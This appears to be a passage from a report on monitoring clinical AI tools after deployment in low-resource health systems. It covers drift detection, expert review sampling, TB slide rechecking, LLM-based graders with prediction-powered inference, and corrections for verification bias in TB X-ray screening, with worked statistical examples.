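These are averages of ten runs, and the heart disease results varied widely between runs. With 50 cases, an older method, Detectron, did better on the heart disease records and photographs, but it needs the original training data on site.

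D3M also raised few false alarms when a change was harmless, which is its main advantage over a plain two-sample test. The researchers trained an AI on records from before 2018 to predict hospital deaths, then ran it on later records. The patients had changed, but the AI stayed about as accurate and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained an AI on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, its accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

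D3M can run on a small device in a clinic because it needs only the AI and the new cases. However, the developer has to build it in, so a ministry can't add it to finished software it has bought. D3M also fails if all the versions make the same mistake. Nguyen and colleagues prove that when the versions disagree no more on new cases than on old ones, the chance of detecting a decline is about as low as the false-alarm rate.

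### Two worlds with the same log

Every method so far uses only the AI's inputs and outputs, which sets a limit that no method of this kind can overcome. Suppose that in two worlds, A and B, a clinic takes the same 10,000 X-rays and the software gives them the same scores. In World B, more people have advanced HIV, and their TB often leaves no visible sign on an X-ray.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
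| People flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| TB cases among them | 50 | 50 |
| People cleared | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| TB cases among them | 5 | 50 |
| Sensitivity | 91% | 50% |

The two logs are identical, so any calculation based on them gives the same result in both worlds, including the counts, the two-sample test, the estimated accuracy and the disagreement between models. The laboratory results for the people flagged are also the same. If the clinic moves from World A to World B over a year, none of these checks raises an alarm, even though the software now misses half the TB cases. Testing 1,000 randomly chosen people among those cleared would find, on average, 0.6 cases in World A and 5.6 in World B, but this requires collecting outcomes that the logs don't contain.

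When the link between inputs and truth changes, the inputs often change somewhat too, and a test might detect that. But the link can change a great deal while the inputs change very little. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of an AI that predicts COVID-19 deaths and was trained before vaccines existed. After vaccination, it would dangerously overestimate the risk. Some malaria tests have failed in a similar way because the parasites changed.

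D3M's mathematical guarantees don't cover this problem, because they assume that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that a deployer usually can't verify such an assumption without explicitly testing it.

An AI that was wrong from its first day in a new population can also go undetected. In the Mozambican clinic, the software found only half of the patients whom clinicians diagnosed with TB. If a clinic like that used its first month as the baseline, later months would look much the same, and all the tests would correctly show no change.

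A baseline from the developer's original accuracy study would avoid this, but it would probably trigger an alarm in almost every new country, because the patients and machines are different. Nobody would know how accurate the software is there, so the deployer should measure its accuracy on a sample of local cases before accepting a local baseline.

### The case for formal tests

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring should consist of formal hypothesis tests with stated error rates. They cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment, and they describe current checks as manual, sporadic and reactive. Their proposal has two stages.

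A two-sample test first looks for a change in the data. If it finds one, another test checks whether the AI has become less accurate by more than an agreed limit, τ. This second test raises an alarm if the evidence is strong enough to reject the hypothesis that M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, where M₀ is the AI's performance before deployment and M₁ is its performance now. The deployer can then look for the groups of patients most affected.

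The main benefit is that everyone agrees on the rules in advance. A developer can't dismiss an awkward result by choosing a new threshold afterwards, and a regulator can repeat the calculation. Stated error rates also force a deployer to plan for false alarms. A programme that tests 20 clinics every week at the 5% level should expect about 52 false alarms a year. At the 1% level it should expect about 10, but it will miss more real changes.

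However, the test for lost accuracy needs the correct answers, which most low-resource clinics lack. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a programme would need about 70 people with confirmed TB, including those the software missed. A clinic that found every case would reach that number in three and a half months if it had 20 TB patients a month, but would need almost six years if it had one a month.

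Combining data from many clinics solves this for a fault that affects all of them, such as a bad software update, but not for a fault at one clinic. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of labels and suggest using substitutes, such as billing codes and laboratory results, or choosing carefully which cases experts should label. The substitutes can also become unreliable. Another weakness of their two-stage design is that a deployer who checks accuracy only after the data have changed will never check in World B. The deployer also needs a small, routine accuracy check that doesn't depend on an alarm.

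The proposal excludes language models, whose answers can vary even when the question stays the same. For an advice line, a deployer can still count, by language and topic, how often the software refers people to a clinic. The deployer can also send the same 50 test questions every week and compare the answers. The test questions would quickly reveal a change made by the model's supplier, but not a change in what users need.

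### Offline clinics and the minimum log

Logs from a clinic without a reliable connection may reach the deployer weeks late or not at all. If a camera fails just after a monthly upload at a clinic that sees 20 patients a day, about 400 people could pass through before anyone outside the clinic sees the problem. The clinics with the worst connections may also have the oldest equipment, so a report based only on the logs that have arrived will probably look too good.

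The device can calculate the simple counts and warn the nurse directly, for example when it has rejected ten images in a row. It can also send each day's totals in a text message, which needs far less bandwidth than uploading images. The deployer should sort records by consultation date, not upload date, or a month of delayed records will look like a sudden rush of patients. It should treat a missing log as unknown, not as zero, and phone any clinic that has sent nothing for two weeks.

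Each entry in the log should hold at least:

- a running number, so that gaps reveal lost entries, and the encounter number that links the entry to the clinic's register
- the date, clinic and device
- the software version and the threshold in use
- whether the image was usable
- the AI's score or confidence, and the advice it displayed
- what the staff member decided, including any override
- for a language model, the full question and answer

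It is easy to forget the threshold when interpreting the share flagged. The Manila project raised its threshold twice in a year, and anyone unaware of this could have mistaken the resulting drop in the share flagged for a fault or a fall in disease.

The entries don't need patients' names, and the clinic can keep the list that links encounter numbers to patients. The full text of questions needs more protection, because people often identify themselves in them. For image-reading tools, the device should also keep the images from a random sample of patients, including people the AI cleared. If it keeps only the flagged images to save space, nobody can look for missed cases later.

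## Expert review of a small random sample

An expert can often tell from a stored X-ray or chat reply that an AI was wrong, even if nobody knows what happened to the patient. The expert reads the record, answers independently and compares that answer with the AI's. This can expose software that was wrong from its first day in a new country, which checking inputs and outputs alone cannot do. But experts are scarcest where the check is most needed, so a deployer has to choose carefully which records the experts read.

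### How to run a review

1. Define the error before anyone looks at the records. For TB software, it might be clearing an X-ray that an expert would have followed up with a sputum test. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of an AI assistant in Kenya, raters used a five-point scale and the researchers counted the two lowest scores as errors.
2. Draw the records at random from the full log, including people the AI cleared. Someone outside the clinic should do this. Drawing from the log, and not from a folder of saved images, also reveals which images are missing.
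3. Hide the AI's answer, because readers who know it may simply agree with it.
4. Have at least two experts read each record separately.
5. Let a more senior expert settle disagreements without knowing who gave which answer. If the experts still can't agree, count the record as uncertain and keep it in the results.
6. Report the uncertainty. Three errors in 300 records is an error rate of 1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%.

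A high rate of agreement between two experts can make them look more reliable than they are. If each independently labels a random 95% of replies safe, they will still agree on about 90% of the replies. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which is 0 when experts agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

### How many records to read

The calculation behind the rule of three also shows how many records experts must read to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, if a share p of all records contain one:

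n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Error rate | Records needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One expert could read 299 X-rays in about ten hours, at two minutes each. An expert who recognises only 80% of errors would have to read 373.

Missed cases usually make up much less than 1% of records. If 1% of the people screened have TB and the software misses one in ten of them, only 0.1% of the X-rays are missed cases, so the last row of the table applies. Reviewers who find a single error also learn little about how common such errors are.

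### Google's eye software at Aravind

Google's eye-screening software has had an unusually thorough review of this kind. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) covers its use by Aravind Eye Hospitals in Tamil Nadu, where it had screened more than 600,000 people. The software grades diabetic retinopathy as mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage) and checks for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. It refers anyone with at least moderate retinopathy, macular oedema or an unreadable image.

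About once a quarter between January 2019 and July 2023, the researchers drew roughly 400 images at random from all uses of the software. The study covers the 4,537 images from Aravind, which came from 4,537 patients at 45 sites. Three US ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 graded each image and tried to reach a consensus.

| | Severe or proliferative retinopathy | All sight-threatening disease |
|---|---|---|
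| Cases in readable images | 146 | 398 |
| Sensitivity | 97.0% | 95.9% |
| Specificity | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Cases the software did not refer | 0% | 3.7% |

The software rated four severe cases as moderate, but it still referred those patients. The sight-threatening cases it failed to refer all involved macular oedema.

The researchers estimate that the software has referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease since 2019. The same calculation suggests it failed to refer about 2,200 people with sight-threatening disease. Many of them probably saw a specialist anyway, because ophthalmologists examined every patient at Aravind's hospitals and remotely reviewed cases from its smaller vision centres. Patients at the diabetes clinics had only the photograph and the software's grade.

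#### What the results leave open

Finding no unreferred cases among 146 is reassuring, but by the rule of three the true rate of non-referral could still be about 2%. At that rate, roughly 450 of 22,200 people with severe disease would be sent home.

The quarterly samples, with about eight severe cases each, were also too small to reveal a decline quickly. If sensitivity had fallen to 85%, there would have been a 27% chance (0.85⁸) of seeing no errors in a quarter. A single error would not have proved a decline either, since software with a sensitivity of 97% makes at least one in 22% of such quarters. Requiring two errors to raise an alarm would limit false alarms to 2% of quarters, but would detect the fall to 85% in only about a third of quarters.

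A full year of samples, with about 32 severe cases, would give a clearer answer. The software would miss about five of them at 85% sensitivity, compared with about one at 97%. But by then it would have screened over 100,000 more people. Charts designed for repeated checks can shorten the delay, but they can't make up for a shortage of cases.

Some of the study's choices probably made the software look better than it was. The researchers left out images on which the three graders could not agree, which were probably the hardest ones. They also checked the software only against the graders' reading of the photographs. Photographs can miss disease at the edge of the retina, and they show macular oedema less reliably than a scan does. If neither the software nor the graders could see a patient's disease, the researchers counted the patient as healthy.

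The accuracy figures also exclude the trouble caused by rejected images. The software rejected 947 images as unreadable for retinopathy and the graders rejected 596, so the software rejected at least 351 that experts could read.

Few ministries could hire 20 US ophthalmologists, so most would have to use local graders and check their accuracy too. Google and its sister company Verily helped run the study, so a ministry would want someone independent to draw the sample. Still, reviewing 400 images a quarter is manageable, and the study found a weakness with macular oedema that complaints would probably never have revealed.

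### How TB laboratories recheck their slides

Laboratories in poor countries were doing blinded expert review long before they had AI. To diagnose TB, a technician stains a sputum smear and looks for the bacteria under a microscope. If the technician misses them, the patient goes home with a false negative result, like someone whom X-ray software has wrongly cleared.

In 2002, CDC and APHL, a US health agency and an association of public health laboratories, coordinated an international guide to checking this work. Its main method is blinded rechecking:

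1. The laboratory keeps its slides. Every quarter, a supervisor uses the laboratory's register to select, say, every tenth slide, whatever the result.
2. A technician at a higher-level laboratory rereads the slides without knowing the first result.
3. If the two results differ, another expert decides, without knowing which laboratory gave which result.
4. The supervisor compares the year's errors with a limit set in advance. The limit is often zero, in which case a single error prompts an investigation.

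The sample size comes from lot quality assurance sampling, which factories use to accept or reject a batch of goods. The method needs few slides because it is used only to check whether each laboratory meets a standard, not to estimate its error rate.

The guide recommends that a laboratory with about 1,000 negative slides a year and 10% of slides positive recheck 96 of the negatives. If that laboratory found only 80% of the positive slides, nearly 3% of its "negative" slides would actually be positive. The guide chose its sample sizes to give a 95% chance of finding at least one such error at that detection rate. A year in which rechecking finds no errors is therefore good evidence that the laboratory finds at least 80% of positives.

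An error is much weaker evidence that the laboratory is bad, because even a laboratory that found 95% of positive slides would have about a 40% chance of an error among the 96. The guide therefore recommends looking for a cause, such as a poor microscope, weak stain or an overworked technician, before drawing conclusions. Allowing one error would reduce false alarms but require a much larger sample.

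The guide also separates major errors from minor ones. Missing the bacteria on a slide is a major error if there are plenty of them, but a minor one if there are fewer than ten in 100 microscope views, because another careful reader could look at different parts of the slide and see none. A review of X-ray software could similarly separate missing an obvious cavity from missing a faint shadow that experts interpret differently.

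#### Does rechecking work?

Hiding the first result from second readers seems to greatly affect how many errors they find. WHO's *External Quality Assessment* describes two Mexican states where laboratories' measured sensitivity was 99.7% and 98.9% when second readers knew the original results. After the states began hiding the results and choosing slides at random, the figures were 86.7% and 84.7%. Hiding the results may explain only part of the difference, because the states made both changes together and the two sets of figures are four years apart. If a large batch produces no disagreements at all, the second readers have probably seen the first results, according to the 2002 guide.

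*Impact of randomized blinded rechecking program* (Nsawotebba, Ibanda and colleagues, 2023) analyses ten years of rechecking in Uganda, where the programme grew from 660 laboratories in 2008 to about 1,400 in 2017. In the original 660, the share of negative results that were wrong fell from 2.9% to 0.7%, and sensitivity rose from 89% to 95%. The study had no comparison group, and Uganda also retrained technicians and replaced old microscopes in those years, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from rechecking. It does show that a low-income country can keep such a programme running for a decade.

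Uganda rechecks 40 slides per laboratory per year, a sample size the guide recommends where about a quarter of slides are positive. In 2017, only 13% of Uganda's rechecked slides were positive. At that rate, a laboratory that missed a fifth of its positive slides would have had about a one-in-four chance that a year's rechecking found no errors.

Experts can recheck slides only if health facilities keep them. *External quality assessment of AFB smear microscopy performances* reports that 19 of 33 private health facilities in Addis Ababa had stored none.

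Lot sampling is harder to use for screening because far fewer of the people tested have the disease. If 1% have TB and the software misses a fifth of them, a deployer would need to sample about 1,500 X-rays per clinic, rather than 96, for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case. Applying the rule to a whole district, or to all clinics with the same machine as a group, would be more practical.

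### Reading more records where errors are likely

Stratified sampling makes better use of the experts' time. The deployer divides the records into groups, samples some groups more heavily than others, and corrects for this when calculating the result. In this invented example, experts read 500 of 10,000 X-rays:

| Group | People | X-rays read | Cases found | Estimated cases in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
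| Flagged | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 500 |
| Cleared, with a score just below the threshold | 1,000 | 200 | 6 | 30 |
| Cleared, with a low score | 8,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The software flagged an estimated 500 of 530 cases, a sensitivity of 94%. The raw count in the sample gives a lower figure, 50 of 56 or 89%, because the sample has a larger share of borderline X-rays than the full set. An ordinary random sample of 500 would have included only about 50 borderline X-rays, and probably one or two cases that the software missed among them.

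The low-scoring X-rays still cause most of the uncertainty. Finding no cases in 200 of them is consistent with a rate of up to 1.5%, which would mean about 120 more missed cases and a sensitivity of 77%. A deployer who skipped this group because its scores looked safe could not put an upper limit on the number of missed cases there.

The groups can also be clinics, cameras or languages. A national sample of 299 X-rays might include only five from a clinic with a faulty machine, so it could easily miss the fault. If the deployer suspects one kind of machine, it should draw a separate sample of X-rays from machines of that kind.

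### A fixed local test set

The Aravind study warns that a software update intended to improve accuracy can reduce it. Waiting for enough new cases to find out could take months, so updates need a different check. A deployer that has saved a set of local images with expert answers can test a new version on them in an afternoon.

The set should include images from every type of camera in use, images from people with common problems such as cataracts, and images from enough people with the disease. Suppose it contains 100 confirmed cases, and a new version misses 12 that the old version caught but catches 2 that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. The comparison is sensitive because both versions read the same images.

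The test set can't reveal a change in patients or equipment, so the deployer still has to review new records and add some to the set. It should also keep the images and answers away from the developer, which might otherwise train the software on them. TB laboratories have a similar problem with panel testing, in which a central laboratory sends out about ten slides with known answers. CDC and APHL consider this less effective than rechecking, because technicians usually know they are being tested and may take extra care.

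A local test set is also useful before buying a product. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial products on eye photographs from 250 people with diabetes in and around Chandigarh in northern India. Sensitivity ranged from 59.7% to 97.7%, and specificity from 14% to 96%. The most sensitive product flagged 446 of the 500 eyes, but a human grader found retinopathy in only 133. That product would have sent nearly everyone to a specialist. Another product, which had US approval, was withdrawn from the study after early results showed low specificity.

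The researchers chose a product with 68.4% sensitivity and 96.0% specificity. After its developer retrained it, the researchers tested the new version on 343 other patients at a health centre in Punjab. The paper reports that sensitivity rose to 99.6% and specificity fell to 64.7%. Those figures can't be right, because the graders found retinopathy in 189 eyes and the software flagged only 124. The counts match almost exactly if the paper swapped the two figures, which would mean that the new version still missed about a third of the eyes with retinopathy. Buyers should therefore ask for the number of cases found and missed, as well as the percentages.

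Even with the right figures, the study can't show whether the retraining helped, because the two versions read photographs of different patients. Running the new version on the original 250 patients' photographs would have answered the question.

### Using an AI reviewer to save experts' time

Replies from a health advice line take longer to check than X-rays, and there may be thousands a day. A second language model can grade them all cheaply, but its grades may be wrong. *Prediction-powered inference* uses experts' answers on a random subset to correct the AI's grades on the rest. For an average such as an error rate, the formula from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, amounts to this:

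estimated error rate = AI reviewer's error rate on the other replies + (experts' rate − AI reviewer's rate) on the subset

Suppose an AI reviewer grades 5,300 replies, and experts also grade 300 of them, chosen at random:

| | Harmful according to the AI reviewer | Harmful according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 replies that experts did not read | 400 (8%) | Unknown |
| 300 replies that experts read | 30 (10%) | 39 (13%) |

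On the 300 replies, the AI reviewer's rate is three percentage points too low, so we add three points to the 8% and estimate 11%. The margin of error is 2.6 points either way if the AI reviewer and the experts disagreed about 15 of the 300. The experts' grades alone would give 13%, with a margin of 3.8 points. Using the AI reviewer adds about as much precision as doubling the number of expert reviews.

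The method works even if the AI reviewer is inaccurate, as long as the experts grade a random subset correctly. An inaccurate reviewer makes the estimate less precise, and the standard remedy is to give its grades less weight.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many expert reviews a deployer still needs when it adds AI ratings. The number depends on R², the share of the variation in experts' ratings that the AI's ratings can predict. Suppose a study would need 200 expert reviews without any AI. If R² is 0.7, it needs 65 expert reviews alongside 2,000 AI ratings, or 100 alongside 400. However many AI ratings it adds, it needs at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 expert reviews. If R² is only 0.1, that minimum is 180, so adding AI ratings is hardly worthwhile.

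Experts should also review more items on topics where the AI reviewer predicts their ratings poorly. In one of Kim's examples, the AI reviewer predicts expert ratings with an R² of 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The cheapest design has experts read 33 items from the first half and 61 from the second.

An AI reviewer may save few expert labels when the system under review is very good. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if the AI reviewer is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction of this type can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. They also show that a reviewer with a high agreement rate can still have a large bias. In the example above, a reviewer that called every reply safe would agree with the experts 87% of the time but miss every harmful reply.

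#### How well AI reviewers match clinicians

AI reviewers do best on narrow questions of fact. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a language model extracted diagnoses from other models' answers and judged whether an answer had merely echoed a clinician. When a clinician checked these results, at least 95% of the items the model had picked out were correct, and the model had found at least 96% of the items it should have. An AI reviewer could probably check just as well whether a reply told a woman to go to hospital.

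Judging whether advice is good is much harder. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked 149 US physicians to compare answers from four AI tools, mostly to questions that doctors had asked at work. Three language models then made the same comparisons. The models and the physicians generally agreed on the best tool but not on the order of the others. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse, the models scored 0.47, 0.27 and −0.20. Combining the three models' judgments gave −0.07. GPT-5.5, which scored lowest, strongly favoured its own answers.

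A ranking of only four tools is a crude measure, and the models had no detailed marking scheme. The physicians agreed with one another only 74% to 77% of the time, so no reviewer could have matched them all. Reviewers also picked the better answer rather than identifying dangerous ones. Still, the result is a strong reason not to replace experts with a panel of AI reviewers.

AI reviewers are particularly weak at catching omissions. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) tested them on X-ray and scan reports with planted errors. The AI reviewers found most of the false findings, but they undercounted omissions when a report left out more than one real finding.

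#### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

If an advice line gives an outdated drug dose, an AI reviewer trained on similar text may mark the dose as correct. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement between two models does not show whether both are right or both are wrong.

Adding AI reviewers helps less than adding independent reviewers would, because AI reviewers tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI reviewers. Together, the ten provided only as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent reviewers. At that correlation, no number of AI reviewers could match five independent ones. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between AI systems, one system seemed significantly better only because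 the analysis ignored the shared errors.

Choosing a reviewer from another developer should help somewhat, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer make more similar errors. It also reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, so choosing the most accurate reviewer may reduce independence. A different type of model may also share the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper "decision models" that did the same grading, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

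Prediction-powered inference can correct for shared mistakes, but only if the experts also read replies that the AI reviewer approved. If deployers sent experts only the flagged replies, as many would be tempted to do to save the experts' time, no expert would see the outdated dose. A sensible compromise is to send experts the flagged replies for quick correction and a separate random sample for estimating the error rate.

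Experts who rely on the same incomplete record as the AI can also make the same mistake. Physicians who read only the notes have rated AI help more highly than physicians who saw the patient.

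## Re-examining patients, including those the AI cleared

A record holds only what someone noticed and wrote down. If a health worker overlooks how pale a patient is, the note won't mention it, an AI that reads the note is unlikely to suggest anaemia, and a physician who reviews the note will probably find the plan reasonable. X-rays can also miss disease, since some people with TB have normal ones. To find such errors, someone has to examine the patient again or do a test that nobody ordered.

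### AI advice at two clinics in Kano

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, did both for 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in the first half of 2025. The visits followed the same steps:

1. A community health worker with a three-year diploma saw the patient and wrote down a diagnosis, tests and treatment.
2. A language model commented on the note, and the health worker could then revise the plan. Nobody used either version to treat the patient.
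3. A physician examined the same patient independently and provided the actual care.
4. Research staff offered patients with relevant symptoms any tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia that the physician had not ordered.
5. The physician read all the results, then rated the health worker's two plans without knowing which one followed the AI's advice.

Academic physicians also reviewed the notes of 59 patients. Two of them rated each patient's plans, again without knowing which was which.

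The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after receiving the AI's advice, and said after 95% of visits that the AI had helped them provide better care.

The physicians who had seen the patients noticed little difference. Their ratings cover 450 visits, because a software fault had fixed the order of the plans in the first weeks. They found errors in about 64% of the plans written without AI. That share was 0.9 percentage points lower with the AI's advice, and the 95% interval, from a fall of 4.0 points to a rise of 2.2, rules out a large improvement. The share of plans that lacked a medicine the patient needed fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

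The laboratory results also showed little gain. This table gives the number of patients with a positive result and how many of them each plan would have tested.

| Condition | Positive results | Health worker alone | Health worker with AI | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The AI's advice led health workers to add 27 anaemia tests, but only one was positive, a lower yield than the study got by testing adults with symptoms. The advice did remove some unnecessary malaria tests. The physicians did not order a test for 45 of the 49 patients with anaemia, so a second examination without the added blood tests would have missed most of these cases.

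#### Why the note reviewers were more impressed

The academic physicians, who had only the records, rated the AI's help much more highly than the on-site physicians did. The table compares both groups' ratings of the 59 patients.

| | Academic physicians | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plans without AI that contained an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change in that share with AI | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
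| How much more often they judged the AI-assisted plan less harmful | +25 points | −7 points |

The 12-point gap in the second row could be chance because there were so few patients, but the gap in the third row is harder to explain that way. The two groups agreed barely more often than chance would predict on whether a plan would cause short-term harm (kappa below 0.1). They were closer on long-term harm, which both thought the AI had reduced, though the on-site physicians' estimate was not statistically significant. The 93% is partly due to how the researchers selected patients. They chose those whose original plan the on-site physician had rated as very harmful, or whose two plans the physician had rated very differently.

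Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The researchers had instructed the AI to treat this as a low priority, but it seems to have changed these patients' plans anyway, and the academic physicians expected larger health benefits from the changes than the on-site physicians did. The academic physicians may have been right, since they had more training. But the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that someone who came in with a sore leg would keep taking blood pressure tablets.

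#### Staff barely filtered the advice

The AI made 3.8 recommendations per patient. The researchers used another language model to compare each one with the physician's plan. About 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away.

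A deployer therefore can't rely on staff to catch bad advice, or treat their satisfaction as evidence that the advice is good. The health workers reported an AI error after only 0.5% of visits, although 10 of the 18 who answered an exit question said the AI sometimes made errors. They may have left errors unreported because reporting one required a written explanation.

Incomplete notes explain only part of the AI's poor advice. When the researchers replaced the health worker's description of the symptoms with the physician's, the AI suggested somewhat better tests, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

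#### Limits, and a use for the result

The study covered two private clinics, which were better staffed than most public ones, and tested one AI system with one set of instructions. A newer model might give better advice. The health workers knew that researchers were watching and that their plans had no consequences. Malaria was rare because it was the dry season. The physicians correctly guessed which plan was AI-assisted 58% of the time, though adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the results. The AI never influenced anyone's care, so the study can't show whether its advice would have made patients healthier.

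The results are still a warning for any monitoring that relies on records, because a reviewer can judge only whether a plan fits the note. A deployer can measure how far note review differs from re-examination by doing both for a random subset of patients. Suppose reviewers find errors in 12% of 1,000 plans. For another 100 patients, reviewers find errors in 10 plans, and physicians who re-examine the patients find errors in 25. Adding the 15-point difference to the 12% gives an estimated error rate of 27%. Experts' grades correct an AI reviewer's estimate in the same way.

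### What a TB programme sees when it tests only flagged people

The usual obstacle in screening is partial verification, which means testing only the people the AI flags. Suppose a programme X-rays 10,000 people, 100 of whom have TB, and uses software with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | TB | No TB | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, so tested | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Cleared, so not tested | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |

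The programme tests 1,070 people, finds 80 cases and sees no missed case.

Testing a random 5% of the cleared group, about 447 people, would find one case on average. The chance of finding none is about (1 − 20/8,930)⁴⁴⁷, or 37%. Each case in the sample represents 20 in the whole group, so the estimated sensitivity is 100% if the sample contains no cases, 80% with one and 67% with two. The programme therefore can't judge from a sample this small whether its software is good.

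#### Correcting for the people nobody tested

The standard remedy is the Begg-Greenes correction. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, it assumes, separately for flagged and cleared people, that the disease is as common among the untested as among the tested.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example in which a scan screens 500 people for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 have cancer. Using only the people who had biopsies, sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%. The correction works as follows:

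- abnormal scans: 100 × 50/75 ≈ 67 cancers
- normal scans: 400 × 5/40 = 50 cancers
- corrected sensitivity: 67 / (67 + 50) ≈ 57%

The correction assumes that the tested people in each group resemble the untested. If doctors ordered biopsies for the 40 people with normal scans because they looked ill, the estimate of 50 cancers is too high. Randomly choosing whom to test avoids this problem, but such corrections still work badly when the study finds few missed cases, which is the problem in the paper's title.

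#### Sampling just below the threshold

Stratified sampling helps here, as it does in expert review. The programme can do the same number of tests but test more of the people whose scores were just below the threshold for a flag. If 16 of the 20 missed cases were in that group, for example, this would probably find more of them than sampling evenly from everyone the AI cleared.

| Cleared people | Number | TB cases | People tested | Cases found on average |
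|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score just below the threshold | 930 | 16 | 300 | 5.2 |
| Lower score | 8,000 | 4 | 147 | 0.1 |

The programme would find about five cases instead of one, and the chance of finding none would fall to about 0.2%. After weighting, each case found in the borderline group represents about three cases (930/300), and each case found in the low-scoring group would represent 54. If the programme finds five borderline cases and no others, it estimates 15 or 16 missed cases and a sensitivity of 84%.

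The Ugandan data support the idea that risk rises with the score. Sung and colleagues report positive sputum tests in 0.8% of people with scores between 0.1 and 0.2 and 2.5% of those with scores between 0.4 and 0.59. Low scorers still account for most of the uncertainty, because finding no cases among 147 of them is compatible with about 160 more missed cases.

Another danger is that false positives inflate the estimate of missed cases. If the sputum test wrongly gives a positive result for 1% of healthy people, a random sample of 447 cleared people will contain four or five false positives and only one real case. Counting every positive result as a missed case would raise the estimate from 20 to about 110. Programmes should therefore confirm each positive result with another sample or a more reliable test, which also keeps healthy people from taking months of TB drugs.

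Estimates in Lesotho, like those in Uganda, depend heavily on untested people. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of TB X-ray software, cites a survey there in which the estimated share of people with TB ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how the researchers handled missing test results.

### Thresholds, software updates and WHO's advice

Raising the threshold saves tests but misses more cases. In a large Philippine project that Chen and colleagues describe, raising it from 0.5 to 0.68 would have increased the share of tests saved from 25% to 42% and the estimated share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. Both estimates of missed cases are probably too low, because the project tested few of the people its software cleared.

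A threshold that suits one product may be dangerous in another. Chen and colleagues cite a South African comparison of 12 products, in which a threshold of 0.5 gave sensitivities from below 50% to 89%. Results also differ between groups of patients. Among people without TB, one product cleared 87% of those who had never had the disease but only 37% of those who had had it before, probably because old scars look like active TB. Two products were about 13 percentage points less sensitive in people with HIV than in people without it.

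The worked example may also overstate the software's sensitivity. *Symptom-agnostic endpoints in tuberculosis vaccine efficacy trials* cites a 2025 systematic review that put sensitivity at 62% for TB with or without symptoms. At that level, the software would miss 38 of the 100 cases, not 20. *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis* describes a pooled analysis of five South African studies in which one product had to flag more than half of the people without TB to reach a sensitivity of 90%.

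#### An update that changed the scores

A software update can change how many people a threshold flags, even if the software gets no better or worse at recognising TB. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of Lunit INSIGHT CXR on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had TB (*Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*).

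| Version | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| New | 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| New | 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

The new version gave higher scores to almost everyone. A programme that kept the old threshold would have done 570 more tests to find 17 more cases. With a new threshold, the two versions performed about equally well.

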